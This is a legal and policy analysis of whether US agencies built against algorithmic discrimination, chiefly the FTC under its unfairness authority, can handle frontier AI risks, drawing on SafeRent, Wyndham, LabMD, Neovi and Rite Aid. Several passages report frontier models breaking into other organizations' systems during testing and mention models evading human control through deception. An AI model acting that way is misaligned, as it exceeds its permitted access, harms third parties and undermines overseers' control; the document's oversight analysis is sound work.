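# Whether Institutions Built for Algorithmic Discrimination Enforcement Can Handle Frontier AI Risks

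## The two kinds of risk and the institutions in question

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system produces or worsens unlawful or unjustified differences in treatment or outcomes that disadvantage a protected group (people who share a trait such as race, sex, age or disability). US agencies and private plaintiffs have fought it for about a decade, mostly with laws that Congress passed long before hiring algorithms were sold. Frontier risks are the severe harms that the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, called frontier models, could cause or enable: large cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control over the models. Government offices that address these risks are much newer. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that Britain opened its AI Security Institute in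 November 2023 and that ten other countries have since set up similar bodies.

The older agencies can compel companies to hand over records and can take them to court. Most of the newer offices can do neither, although their staff know how to test a model for hacking skill. It therefore matters in practice whether the older agencies' powers and skills would work for the newer dangers. That depends first on how similar the newer dangers are to the older ones.

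### A tenant score

In spring 2021, Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts and received an email saying that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy (Bedayn, 2024, *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*). The denial was based on a score from SafeRent Solutions, a company that rates rental applicants for landlords. Louis sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent on time or early for 16 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

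A housing voucher is a public subsidy paid to the landlord that covers, on average, over 73 percent of the monthly rent, according to Cohen Milstein, a plaintiffs' law firm. Louis's lawyers argued that SafeRent's formula gave no weight to the voucher and too much to credit history, where Black and Hispanic applicants have lower median scores. If they were right, the score overstated the risk of renting to voucher holders, and did so along racial lines, even though no one had programmed a racial preference. Lawyers call this disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. It is unlawful unless the firm can justify the practice and no less discriminatory option would serve. Disparate treatment, by contrast, is intentional discrimination.

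Bias can also come from the examples a system learns from. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort its applicants. The school used its past admissions decisions as examples of good choices. Those decisions had disfavored women and people with an immigrant background, and the program did too.

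Louis's lawsuit ended in November 2024, when a federal judge approved a settlement of $2.275 million. SafeRent admitted no fault but agreed to stop showing its score for applicants with vouchers, and to use a new score only after an outside party acceptable to the plaintiffs had validated it. By then Louis had long since found another apartment, which cost $200 more and was in a less desirable area.

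### A model that helps an attacker

Suppose someone wants to shut down a regional hospital network but cannot write the code to break into it. A capable enough model could search the network's software for flaws, write a program that exploits one, and try something else if that fails. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines frontier AI by the dangerous capabilities a model might have. Its examples include enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, evading human control through deception, and, as in this hypothetical case, offensive cyber skill that could cause catastrophic harm.

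They judged that the models then on the market did not yet appear to have such capabilities. The cyber part of that judgment quickly became outdated. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks in its test suite that frontier models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

Hacking capabilities raise a problem that Louis's case did not, because the skill an attacker uses to find a flaw also helps an engineer find and repair it. Anderljung and colleagues allowed that defenders might gain more than attackers. A landlord's score that wrongly marks down voucher holders has no comparable good use, so a regulator can order the company to stop using it that way. For a hacking capability, the regulator has to decide who should have access and with what safeguards.

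### Where the two part ways

Discriminatory decisions are frequent enough to study statistically. A scoring company issues thousands of results, and an investigator can split them by group and compare the rates. There is no comparable sample of epidemics started with a chatbot's help, and the goal is to prevent them altogether. Evidence about frontier risk therefore comes largely from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Estimating how likely that harm is requires further argument.

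The victims differ too. In the SafeRent case, the *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024) describes the people entitled to a remedy as voucher holders whom a property in Massachusetts has turned down since May 25, 2021 because of their SafeRent score, with a separate class for the Black and Hispanic applicants among them. A court can send those people money. The potential victims of an engineered pathogen are the whole public, and before the release no particular person has a claim to bring. The contrast has exceptions. Many people never learn that a score discriminated against them, since, as Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, outsiders often cannot tell why an automated system reached its result. A company that suffers an AI-driven break-in is as identifiable as any tenant.

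The two kinds of risk differ more sharply in when they cause harm. Bias may enter a model during training, but a biased screening tool turns people away only once someone uses it. A frontier model can do damage while it is still in the laboratory. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organizations during testing, days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar intrusion. A law that applies only once a company sells a product or uses it on customers would take effect only after such an event, if it applied at all.

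The legal standard is more settled for discrimination than for frontier AI. Discrimination law rests on statutes such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fair Housing Act of 1968, and decades of rulings have settled which questions a court asks. Answering them can still be hard. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, studied 15 US enforcement actions and found recurring trouble with measuring the impact, getting information from companies, and working without records of who belongs to which group. For frontier models, the questions themselves are unsettled. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear where to draw the line for a sufficiently dangerous capability and that their own definition was too imprecise for use in regulation. Three years later, *Guardrails for growth*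 (2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed defining the harms and the acceptable risks first among the gaps.

### The institutions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer-protection and competition law across most of the economy. Its unfairness authority covers practices that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The agency has used its general powers against the drugstore chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) handles discrimination at work. It settled with iTutor, a tutoring company, over recruiting software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) covers lending and other consumer finance,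 partly through supervision, which means routinely inspecting firms whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development investigates complaints of housing discrimination. The Justice Department's civil rights division brings lawsuits under the federal civil rights statutes, and the department also filed a statement of interest supporting Louis's side in court. State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer and civil rights laws, often alongside the federal agencies. In New York City, Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias.

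The US body for frontier AI risks is a small division of the Commerce Department. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models for hacking skill and for their ability to help with biological or nuclear weapons, as Johnson reported for the news site CyberScoop in July 2026. Companies take part by agreement, and in May the center, then still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release.

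Britain's AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organization inside the government's science and technology department whose job is to inform governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models directly, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Its remit also covers both kinds of risk. The Commission's list of systemic risks, which McNeil quotes, includes chemical and biological incidents, cyber offense, loss of control, and threats to fundamental rights, a category broad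 enough to include discrimination.

### Existing law, larger agencies or new ones

Some people would rely mainly on existing law. Zuiderveen Borgesius took roughly this view of discrimination in 2018, urging better enforcement of non-discrimination and data protection law. He expected some new rules to be necessary but wanted them written sector by sector, because AI has too many uses for one set of rules. This argument fits tenant scores and credit models well but frontier models badly, because a general-purpose model isn't confined to one sector and the same product drafts letters, debugs code and answers chemistry questions. A defender of existing law can reply that fraud, computer crime and unfair business practices are illegal in every sector, and that the FTC already enforces one such general rule.

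Others would extend existing bodies. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause would add powers over frontier AI to a cybersecurity regime. In the United States, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues for building up CAISI, the center in the Commerce Department. The FTC or a state attorney general's office could also be extended, since each already has legal power, but it would still need to hire technical staff.

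The case for new institutions starts from the properties of the models. Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and that models spread quickly. They concluded that rules have to apply before release, and suggested either a supervisory authority with power to punish violations or a licensing system. No US consumer or civil rights agency now licenses AI models. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* made a narrower proposal. It calls for a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims currently depend on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose.

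### Four questions for any institution

Whichever course a government takes, the same questions apply to the institution that gets the job: whether it can find out what is happening, judge whether that is acceptable, act in time with a remedy that works, and keep its staff, money and independence.

Most frontier offices are weakest at finding out about problems. After the OpenAI intrusion in July, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office now has a legal route to such information and sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The FTC can similarly issue a civil investigative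 demand, a compulsory order for documents, written answers or testimony, before any lawsuit, but this helps only if the agency knows what to ask for.

Judging a risk requires a standard and people who can apply it. Investigators examining a hiring tool can start from the four-fifths rule in the EEOC's guidelines. This rule of thumb treats one group's selection rate as substantially different from another's when it is less than 80 percent of that rate. There is no similar agreed figure for how much help with a cyberattack is too much for an AI model to give.

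A remedy can be adequate in substance and still come too late. About three and a half years passed between Louis being refused housing and her settlement. That is slow for a tenant, and would be useless against an attack that unfolds over a weekend. Some frontier harms also cannot be remedied after the fact. The AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. The Commons committee counts the lack of a power to stop a model among Britain's gaps, and lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release as a separate item.

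Whether an institution keeps its other abilities depends on its staff, money and independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not check the center's judgment against it.

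### Help or displacement

When an institution takes on both kinds of risk, work on one may make work on the other cheaper or better (complementarity), or it may take staff, money, attention or political support away from the other (crowding-out). Anderljung and colleagues aimed for complementarity, intending frontier regulation to "complement and bolster" efforts against the harms of current systems.

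Crowding-out and complementarity can occur together, which makes them easy to misread. Suppose an agency has 100 investigators who close 50 discrimination cases a year, and it moves 20 of them to frontier models. If the remaining 80 close 40 cases, closures have fallen in proportion to staff, which is crowding-out alone. If they close 46 because they have borrowed the frontier team's method for getting usable records from model developers, complementarity has made up part of the loss. If they close 55, it has more than made up for the loss.

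Changes in case totals are not enough to show whether discrimination work and frontier AI work complement or crowd out each other, because budgets and elections also affect the totals. A larger appropriation can increase both kinds of work even if neither helps the other, and a hostile administration can cut both. More specific evidence for complementarity would be a single document order, testing team or expert witness that served both kinds of case, or a method that moved from one kind of case to the other and shortened the work. Evidence for crowding-out would be investigators transferred and not replaced, discrimination cases dropped when frontier work began, or a bill that lost its civil rights provisions to win votes for its safety provisions (or the reverse). Frontier work cannot have caused a fall in discrimination cases that began before the agency had any frontier work.

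## What the FTC's unfairness law can reach

Of the older agencies, the FTC enforces the most general law. Civil rights statutes cover particular kinds of decisions, such as hiring, lending and renting, while Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. A developer that lies about its safety tests is liable for deception. Unfairness doesn't require a lie, so it could also cover a developer that was honest but careless.

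Congress tightly limits the FTC's unfairness authority because of a dispute over children's advertising. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts how the FTC proposed in 1978 to limit television ads for sugary foods on children's programs. The Washington Post's editorial board scoffed that the plan would make the agency a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers. The Commission explained in a 1980 policy statement how it would judge unfairness, and in 1994 Congress wrote a three-part test into the statute.

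### The test applied to three cases

Under Section 5(n) of the FTC Act, 15 U.S.C. 45(n), the Commission can declare a practice unfair only if it causes or is "likely to cause" substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The injury need not have happened yet. The Commission may treat established public policy as evidence but not as the primary basis for its decision, so it must show actual or likely injury even when it is certain that racial bias or help with nerve agents violates public policy.

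Three cases help show what the FTC's unfairness law can reach. In the first, which resembles the FTC's complaint against Rite Aid, a drugstore's face-recognition cameras wrongly match shoppers to photos of suspected thieves, and do so more often for some racial groups. In the second, a developer's model gets out onto the internet during a test of its hacking skill and breaks into another company's servers. In the third, a developer releases a model that will probably never do anything terrible but might someday help somebody start an epidemic.

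The Commission's 1980 statement mainly counted lost money and threats to health or safety as injury, including small losses spread over many people. Emotional distress alone would usually not count. Shoppers whom employees follow, search or throw out because of a false match have suffered more than distress, particularly if they came for medicine. In the hacking case the injury has already happened, since the victim has paid for repairs and its users may have lost data. The victim is a software company, though, and not clearly a consumer. The FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers, and a federal district court in Illinois accepted that view in 2008, in *FTC v. IFC Credit*, but the agency would be safer relying on the injury to the company's users. In the epidemic case nobody has been hurt yet, so the FTC would have to show that the conduct is "likely to cause" injury.

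The agency can most easily prove that the victims could not reasonably have avoided the harm. Shoppers do not know how accurate the cameras are, and people cannot opt out of exposure to an epidemic. The hacked company never dealt with the developer, although the developer might argue that a competent company would have patched its servers.

Whether a practice's benefits outweigh its harms depends on how the FTC describes the practice. The FTC can accept that face recognition may well prevent theft and limit its objection to using it without testing its accuracy or training the staff who act on the alerts. Testing a model for hacking skill is also valuable, because it shows developers what the model can do. The FTC could limit its objection to running the test with an open internet connection, and the relevant benefit would then be whatever the connection added.

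The prohibition does not require a sale. It covers practices "in or affecting commerce", so the FTC could argue that it applies to a model still in the laboratory once that model disrupts someone else's business. The victim does not have to be in the United States either. In 2006, Congress extended the prohibition to practices that foreseeably injure people in the country or involve material conduct there, and made restitution available to foreign victims. In the edition of the code published in 2024, that extension expires on September 30, 2027.

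### Pricing a small chance of a catastrophe

Suppose a model is worth $2 billion a year to its users and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If the FTC claims that releasing the model is the unfair practice, it loses, because it has to argue that $50 million in expected harm outweighs $2 billion in benefits.

Suppose the developer could have added a safeguard that costs $10 million a year and halves the chance of the disaster, cutting the expected harm from $50 million to $25 million. If the FTC defines the unfair practice as releasing the model without the safeguard, the $2 billion in benefits no longer counts, because users get it either way. The test then compares $25 million of avoided harm with the safeguard's $10 million cost, so omitting the safeguard can fail it.

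The same cost-benefit comparison limits what the agency can demand. A second $10 million safeguard that halved the remaining risk would save $12.5 million, so it would also be worth its cost. A third would save only $6.25 million, less than it cost. Lost benefits also count as costs. If the first safeguard made the model refuse so many legitimate questions that security engineers lost $20 million worth of help, its total cost would be $30 million and the developer could lawfully leave it out.

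The weak point is the probability, which nobody can measure from past cases. The result is very sensitive to it:

| Yearly chance of a $50 billion harm | Expected yearly harm | Saved by halving the chance | Is a $10 million safeguard worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $500 million | $250 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | $25 million | Yes |
| 1 in 2,500 | $20 million | $10 million | Break-even |
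| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | $2.5 million | No |

If an FTC expert put the probability of harm at 1 in 1,000 and a company expert put it at 1 in 10,000, both would sound reasonable, and the outcome would depend on which one the judge believed. A larger harm lowers the break-even probability in proportion, so for a $500 billion harm, the same safeguard breaks even at 1 in 25,000. The agency has a stronger case for safeguards that cost almost nothing, such as disconnecting a hacking test from the internet, because their expected benefits exceed their cost at nearly any probability an expert might name.

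### What Wyndham settled about security

The nearest precedent comes from data security. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card data from more than 600,000 guests. The FTC sued, claiming that Wyndham's poor security was unfair and alleging over $10 million in fraud losses. In 2015, the Third Circuit Court of Appeals refused Wyndham's request to dismiss the case.

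*Wyndham Decision Highlights FTC Role in Cybersecurity* (Truth on the Market, 2015) quotes the judges' description of the unfairness test as a cost-benefit analysis. The test weighs the probability and expected size of the harm at a given level of security against the cost to consumers of stronger security. As in the safeguard example, the judges compared levels of protection rather than asking whether hotels do more good than harm.

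Wyndham also argued that "unfair" implies unscrupulous conduct and so cannot describe an ordinary business that criminals have victimized. According to Midpage's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham*, the court rejected this argument and held that foreseeable, substantial injury is enough. If outsiders misused an AI developer's model, the developer would probably raise the same defense and lose for the same reason.

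The court also held that Wyndham had no right to advance notice of the specific security measures Section 5 requires, according to Inside Privacy's *Third Circuit Upholds FTC’s Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham*. The judges thought the company could have learned enough from the FTC's guidebook and earlier complaints. They added that after the second break-in it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a court might find its practices inadequate, as a litigation alert on JD Supra notes. A frontier developer that has already seen one of its models escape a test is in Wyndham's position after a hack, but a developer facing a type of harm that has never occurred is not. The FTC also has no comparable guidebooks or complaints about loss of control.

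The court in *Wyndham* decided only that the case could proceed. The FTC still had to prove all three elements, and a second commentary on JD Supra notes that the court thought even those might not be enough. Wyndham settled in December 2015, so no court weighed the actual costs of its firewalls against the fraud.

### Whether a remote danger is "likely"

Even if the FTC's case passes the cost-benefit comparison, it fails if the injury doesn't meet the first part of the test, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of injury might not. The most direct case on this question involved LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Georgia. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a billing computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. A security company found and downloaded the file in 2008. The FTC could not show that anyone had misused the data.

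The agency's own administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015 for lack of actual or probable harm. The commissioners reversed the decision the next year, reasoning that a practice can be unfair if the possible injury is large, even when its probability is low. That reading would fit frontier risks well, but in November 2016 the Eleventh Circuit suspended the FTC's order while LabMD appealed. The judges wrote that they did not read "likely" to include something of low likelihood, and found the Commission's contrary reading unreasonable.

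That was a preliminary order, and the court's final ruling in 2018 did not decide the point. The FTC can cite older material, including its 1984 decision that International Harvester acted unfairly by failing to warn farmers about a rare but disfiguring type of tractor fire, but those fires had already burned people. Since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes, the FTC's own interpretation of "likely" has carried less weight.

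A careful FTC lawyer would therefore avoid resting a complaint on the catastrophe alone. Suppose a developer's missing safeguard lets criminals use its model for thousands of ordinary break-ins a year and also creates a small chance of a catastrophe. The break-ins are clearly likely, so they satisfy the first element, and the risk of catastrophe can then add weight to the third. This approach doesn't help with a danger that has no common, minor version. Small-scale extortion with a model is easy to imagine. A routine loss of human control is harder to picture, although unauthorized actions during tests come close.

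### Harm done through other people

The person who misuses a model will usually be a third party, and developers will argue that the criminal caused the harm. *FTC v. Neovi*, a 2010 Ninth Circuit decision, is the strongest authority against that defense. Neovi ran a website, Qchex, that let users create and send checks drawn on any bank account whose number they typed in, and it did little to verify that the account was theirs. Over about six years the company froze more than 13,000 user accounts for fraud, but those users had already drawn nearly 155,000 checks worth around $400 million.

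The court held Neovi liable for its own conduct because the company had created and controlled a system that facilitated fraud and knew how high the fraud rate was. The court also repeated that an injury is substantial if it "raises a significant risk of concrete harm". Many of the people who lost money had never heard of Qchex, so injured consumers need not be the defendant's customers. This makes the case useful where a model attacks strangers.

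*Neovi* helps the FTC most where the developer's own records show abuse. A company that has logged hundreds of users asking its model to write ransomware, and has left their accounts open, looks much like Qchex. A newly released model has no record of abuse for its developer to know about. The law should not reward a developer for refusing to look for abuse. Foreseeability may cover such a developer, but the Ninth Circuit did not have to decide that question.

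The FTC's current leadership is more skeptical of such claims. In 2024 the agency accused Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate product reviews, of unfairness and of supplying the means for others to deceive. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now chairman, dissented. He argued that liability for supplying the means traditionally covers misleading marketing material that others pass on, and products that are inherently deceptive or have no purpose except helping people break the law. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Dunstan, Szóka and Jung, 2025) quotes the dissent at length. A frontier model has many lawful uses and would fall outside that description. Qchex also fell outside it, because it printed honest checks as well as fraudulent ones, but the Ninth Circuit still held it liable.

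### Orders a court will enforce, and money

In 2018, ten years after the leak, the Eleventh Circuit struck down the FTC's order against LabMD. The court assumed for argument's sake that careless data security could be unfair. But the order told LabMD to set up a reasonable data-security program without forbidding any specific act, and the judges thought this was unenforceable because a court could not tell when LabMD had complied. They also wrote that unfairness needs some basis in established law, such as the common law of negligence.

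An order telling an AI developer to take reasonable steps against loss of control would have the same defect. The FTC would need to write requirements a judge could check, such as running hacking evaluations without internet access, keeping logs for a fixed period and having an outside assessor review them. Specific requirements go out of date, though, and FTC orders often last 20 years. The statute lets the Commission reopen an order when facts change, and a company can ask for changes and get an answer within 120 days. But AI methods change several times a year, so the Commission would have to reopen the order repeatedly.

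In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency seek injunctions in federal court, does not let it make defendants pay back what they took. The FTC had won about $1.3 billion against a payday-loan business under that section, and had used it to recover money for decades, including in *Neovi*.

Section 19 of the Act still gives the FTC a narrower way to recover money for consumers. The FTC can use it if a company broke one of the agency's rules. Otherwise, it must first win an administrative order and then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This second route works against swindlers, but it works badly against a developer whose model escaped its control, because that developer is more likely to have been careless than dishonest.

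### What the statute leaves out

Several more limits come from the design of the Act, and they matter more for frontier models than for tenant scores.

The FTC has no general power to approve products before sale. It can bring an administrative case when it has reason to believe that a company "has been or is using" an unfair practice, and the hearing comes at least 30 days after the complaint. In an emergency, it can ask a federal judge for an injunction under Section 13(b), but only against someone who is violating the law or is about to. The Third Circuit held in *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019) that conduct long past does not qualify. A developer that shut off internet access the morning after an intrusion could argue that it was neither violating the law nor about to.

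Penalties for a first violation are also limited, because Section 5 carries no fine by itself. Under subsections (l) and (m), the FTC can seek a civil penalty when a company breaks a final order, knowingly breaks a rule, or knowingly does what the Commission condemned in an earlier case against someone else. The statutory maximum is $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments have raised to more than $50,000. For the last of these routes, the earlier order does not count if it came from a settlement. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter to the commissioners, counted thirteen consumer-protection cases involving AI on the agency's website in March and found that none appeared to have ended in a decision on the merits. If that count is right, none of those cases gave the FTC an order it could use to fine another AI company. Settling a case costs the agency less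 than litigating it, but does not produce an order that would help deter other companies.

A rule would solve the penalty problem and probably the fair-notice problem. But the FTC writes consumer-protection rules under the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, which adds steps most agencies do not face, including an advance notice and informal hearings. Such rules usually take years. The agency must also have reason to believe the practice is prevalent. Biased scoring could meet that standard, because many landlords and employers buy scores. Dangerous behavior by a handful of frontier developers is less likely to meet it, especially when the risk is unusual.

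Finally, the Act covers only companies organized for their own profit or that of their members. A charity that trained and released a model on its own might fall outside it, as would most universities. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their models through profit-making companies, so today this gap affects smaller open-model projects more than the leading laboratories. The Act also exempts banks and telephone carriers, which matters a good deal for lending but little for frontier development.

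### The gap-filling argument

The best-developed case for extending the FTC's unfairness authority to AI concerns discrimination. In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, Selbst and Barocas (2023) argue that the FTC can reach four things that civil rights statutes tend to miss: areas of commerce that no such statute covers; companies other than the employer, lender or landlord who makes the final decision; harms the statutes do not list; and business practices that promote discrimination without being discriminatory themselves. The statutes do sometimes reach the second group, since Mary Louis was able to sue her scoring company under housing law.

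Selbst and Barocas take the FTC's data security work as their model. Over two decades, the agency built something like a common law in that area, using guidance to show good practice and public settlements to show bad practice. Selbst and Barocas think the three-part unfairness test will usually be easy to satisfy, and they respond to the objections that unfairness does not include discrimination and that courts will want clearer permission from Congress.

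A federal court has since considered both objections, though in a case against a different agency. In September 2023 a judge in Texas threw out the CFPB's attempt to treat discrimination as an unfair practice in its inspections. The CFPB's definition of unfairness closely follows the FTC's. The judge relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance. One district court ruling does not settle the matter, but it shows that the argument is vulnerable even when applied to discrimination.

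Three of the four gaps carry over well to frontier risks. No federal statute sets safety rules for frontier models, so the gap in coverage is wider than for discrimination, where Congress has legislated on jobs, credit and housing. The FTC could also pursue the developer rather than the criminal, who may be abroad or anonymous. Business practices carry over because releasing a model without testing it resembles selling a hiring tool without testing it.

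The argument is weaker for frontier AI risks. Selbst and Barocas write about injuries that happen constantly and that an investigator can count. Before a catastrophe happens, the FTC has no injuries to count, so it runs into the LabMD problem. It also has less public policy to rely on. Six decades of civil rights law support the view that racial bias is wrong and give a court a rough idea of what it looks like. For frontier safety, the FTC could cite a few recent state laws on AI developers, the developers' own published safety policies, and the criminal laws against hacking and biological weapons, but none of these sets how much risk a developer may run. The major questions objection is also stronger, because requiring a whole industry to adopt particular safeguards before release looks much more like a licensing system than a lawsuit over a biased camera does.

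### Fifth of eleven

The short answer in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, is that the US government could not track and license frontier models without a new statute. The memo ranks existing powers in eleven sections by how much they might contribute. The FTC's authority is fifth, behind the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency powers and conditions on federal money, and ahead of foreign investment review, copyright, antitrust and the laws against biological and chemical weapons.

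The Institute puts the FTC that high partly because of its data-security settlements, which required companies to adopt good practices and submit to outside audits. Some settlements even made companies delete models built from illegally collected data. The Institute also notes that unfairness covers likely as well as actual harm, and that the FTC can act against a company whose product others foreseeably misuse. If courts agreed that selling a model without following safety practices was unfair, the FTC could build something resembling a licensing regime case by case. The Institute considers this a stopgap and thinks licensing by the FTC is unlikely.

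It was more hopeful about the FTC's power to gather information. Under Section 6(b) of the Act, the FTC can order companies to hand over confidential business information for an industry study without accusing them of wrongdoing. This may be the agency's most useful power over frontier AI, since the FTC can use it before any injury occurs and without showing that one is likely. But a study is not an inspection, and the FTC would need staff who could tell a thorough evaluation report from a thin one.

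The Institute, however, saw little sign that the FTC wanted the job. It repeated other commentators' description of unfairness as an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development, which the agency has never handled, and worried that the FTC's divisive reputation could make AI safety a partisan issue. The memo's ranking is also out of date, because its leading example of a power already in use was a reporting requirement that rested on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation slightly improves the FTC's relative position but does not strengthen its legal authority.

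### The case for using it sparingly

TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, accepts that Section 5 applies to AI but objects to how the FTC applies it. Dunstan and colleagues argue that what the agency calls its common law lacks the testing by judges that makes common law work. Nearly every company settles, so an AI developer trying to learn what is unfair must read complaints that nobody contested and blog posts that the agency may take down. In 2025 the FTC deleted several of its posts about AI without explanation.

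TechFreedom regards Rytr as the only unfairness case directly about an AI product, and thinks it a poor guide. The FTC alleged that the review feature had almost no legitimate use and could generate unlimited convincing text. Many general-purpose models can also write convincing fake reviews, and the complaint does not show what separates them from Rytr's feature. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, who dissented along with Ferguson, warned that holding a neutral tool liable for its users' misconduct would discourage developers in general. Open models, which anyone can modify, would face the most risk. As remedies, TechFreedom proposes public workshops, letters explaining why the agency closed a case, and a policy statement with concrete examples.

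The fair-notice objection is strongest for new kinds of danger. *Wyndham* answers it for a company that hackers have already breached twice, but it does not establish how many weeks of testing for biological risk are enough. The objection about neutral tools is weaker. It is a good reason not to hold developers responsible for every misuse, but under the safeguard comparison a developer is responsible only for leaving out a precaution that was worth its cost.

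The FTC did propose a policy statement in 2026, but on a different subject. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models and when it overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". On July 1, the FTC (2026) proposed to treat it as potentially deceptive for a company to distort its system's answers for undisclosed ideological ends. It said that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, a law against algorithmic discrimination, appears to coerce companies into altering what their models produce, and argued that federal law overrides the act where the two conflict. Selbst and Barocas had wanted the FTC to use Section 5 to fill gaps in discrimination law, whereas this proposal would use it to create one.

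Critics also opposed the FTC's proposal. TechFreedom had argued in March that Section 5 by its terms overrides no state law, and that with no decided AI cases the agency had no settled law to summarize. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, filed joint comments with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future asking the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They objected that it exceeds the agency's authority under Section 5 and violates the First Amendment by making the Commission a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. The First Amendment objection could arise again in a frontier AI case if the FTC claimed that a model's answers about chemistry were themselves the unfair practice. A complaint about a missing safeguard or a badly isolated test would be easier to defend because it would concern the company's conduct rather than the content of the answers.

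The official summary of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) mentions only the ban on deception, so it does not help a developer decide whether skipping a $10 million safeguard is lawful.

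## What the FTC has done in its AI cases

In most of its AI cases, the FTC has accused companies of exaggerating what their products could do. The main exception is the drugstore chain Rite Aid, which the FTC accused in December 2023 of using face recognition carelessly. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* calls the case the agency's first Section 5 action over algorithmic bias. It is also the closest the FTC has come to a case about AI safety.

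### Rite Aid's cameras

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid ran face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it believed had stolen or caused trouble there before. Employees uploaded pictures of these people to a watchlist, often blurry ones from security video or their own phones. According to the FTC, the company told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. When the software matched a shopper to a picture, employees got an alert on a company phone. For most people on the list, employees were to approach the shopper, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

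Many matches were wrong, and some were impossible. In one five-day period, the system reported the same person more than 900 times in over 130 stores between New York and Seattle. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx added a photo that set off more than 1,000 alerts over the next several months, 99 percent of them around Los Angeles. They were nearly 5 percent of all alerts in that period, so the whole chain generated only about 20,000, few enough that one employee with a spreadsheet could have noticed the problem.

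Rite Aid never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, although the vendor expressly refused to vouch for it. Rite Aid knew about the false matches by the time it hired a second vendor but still did not ask for test results. Staff training mostly covered how to use the website and add faces. The second system let employees report a bad match, but the FTC alleged that Rite Aid did nothing to make sure they did.

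Because of false matches, employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families, and sent some away without their medicine. The FTC defined the unfair practice narrowly, as using the cameras without reasonable steps to limit the harm from false matches.

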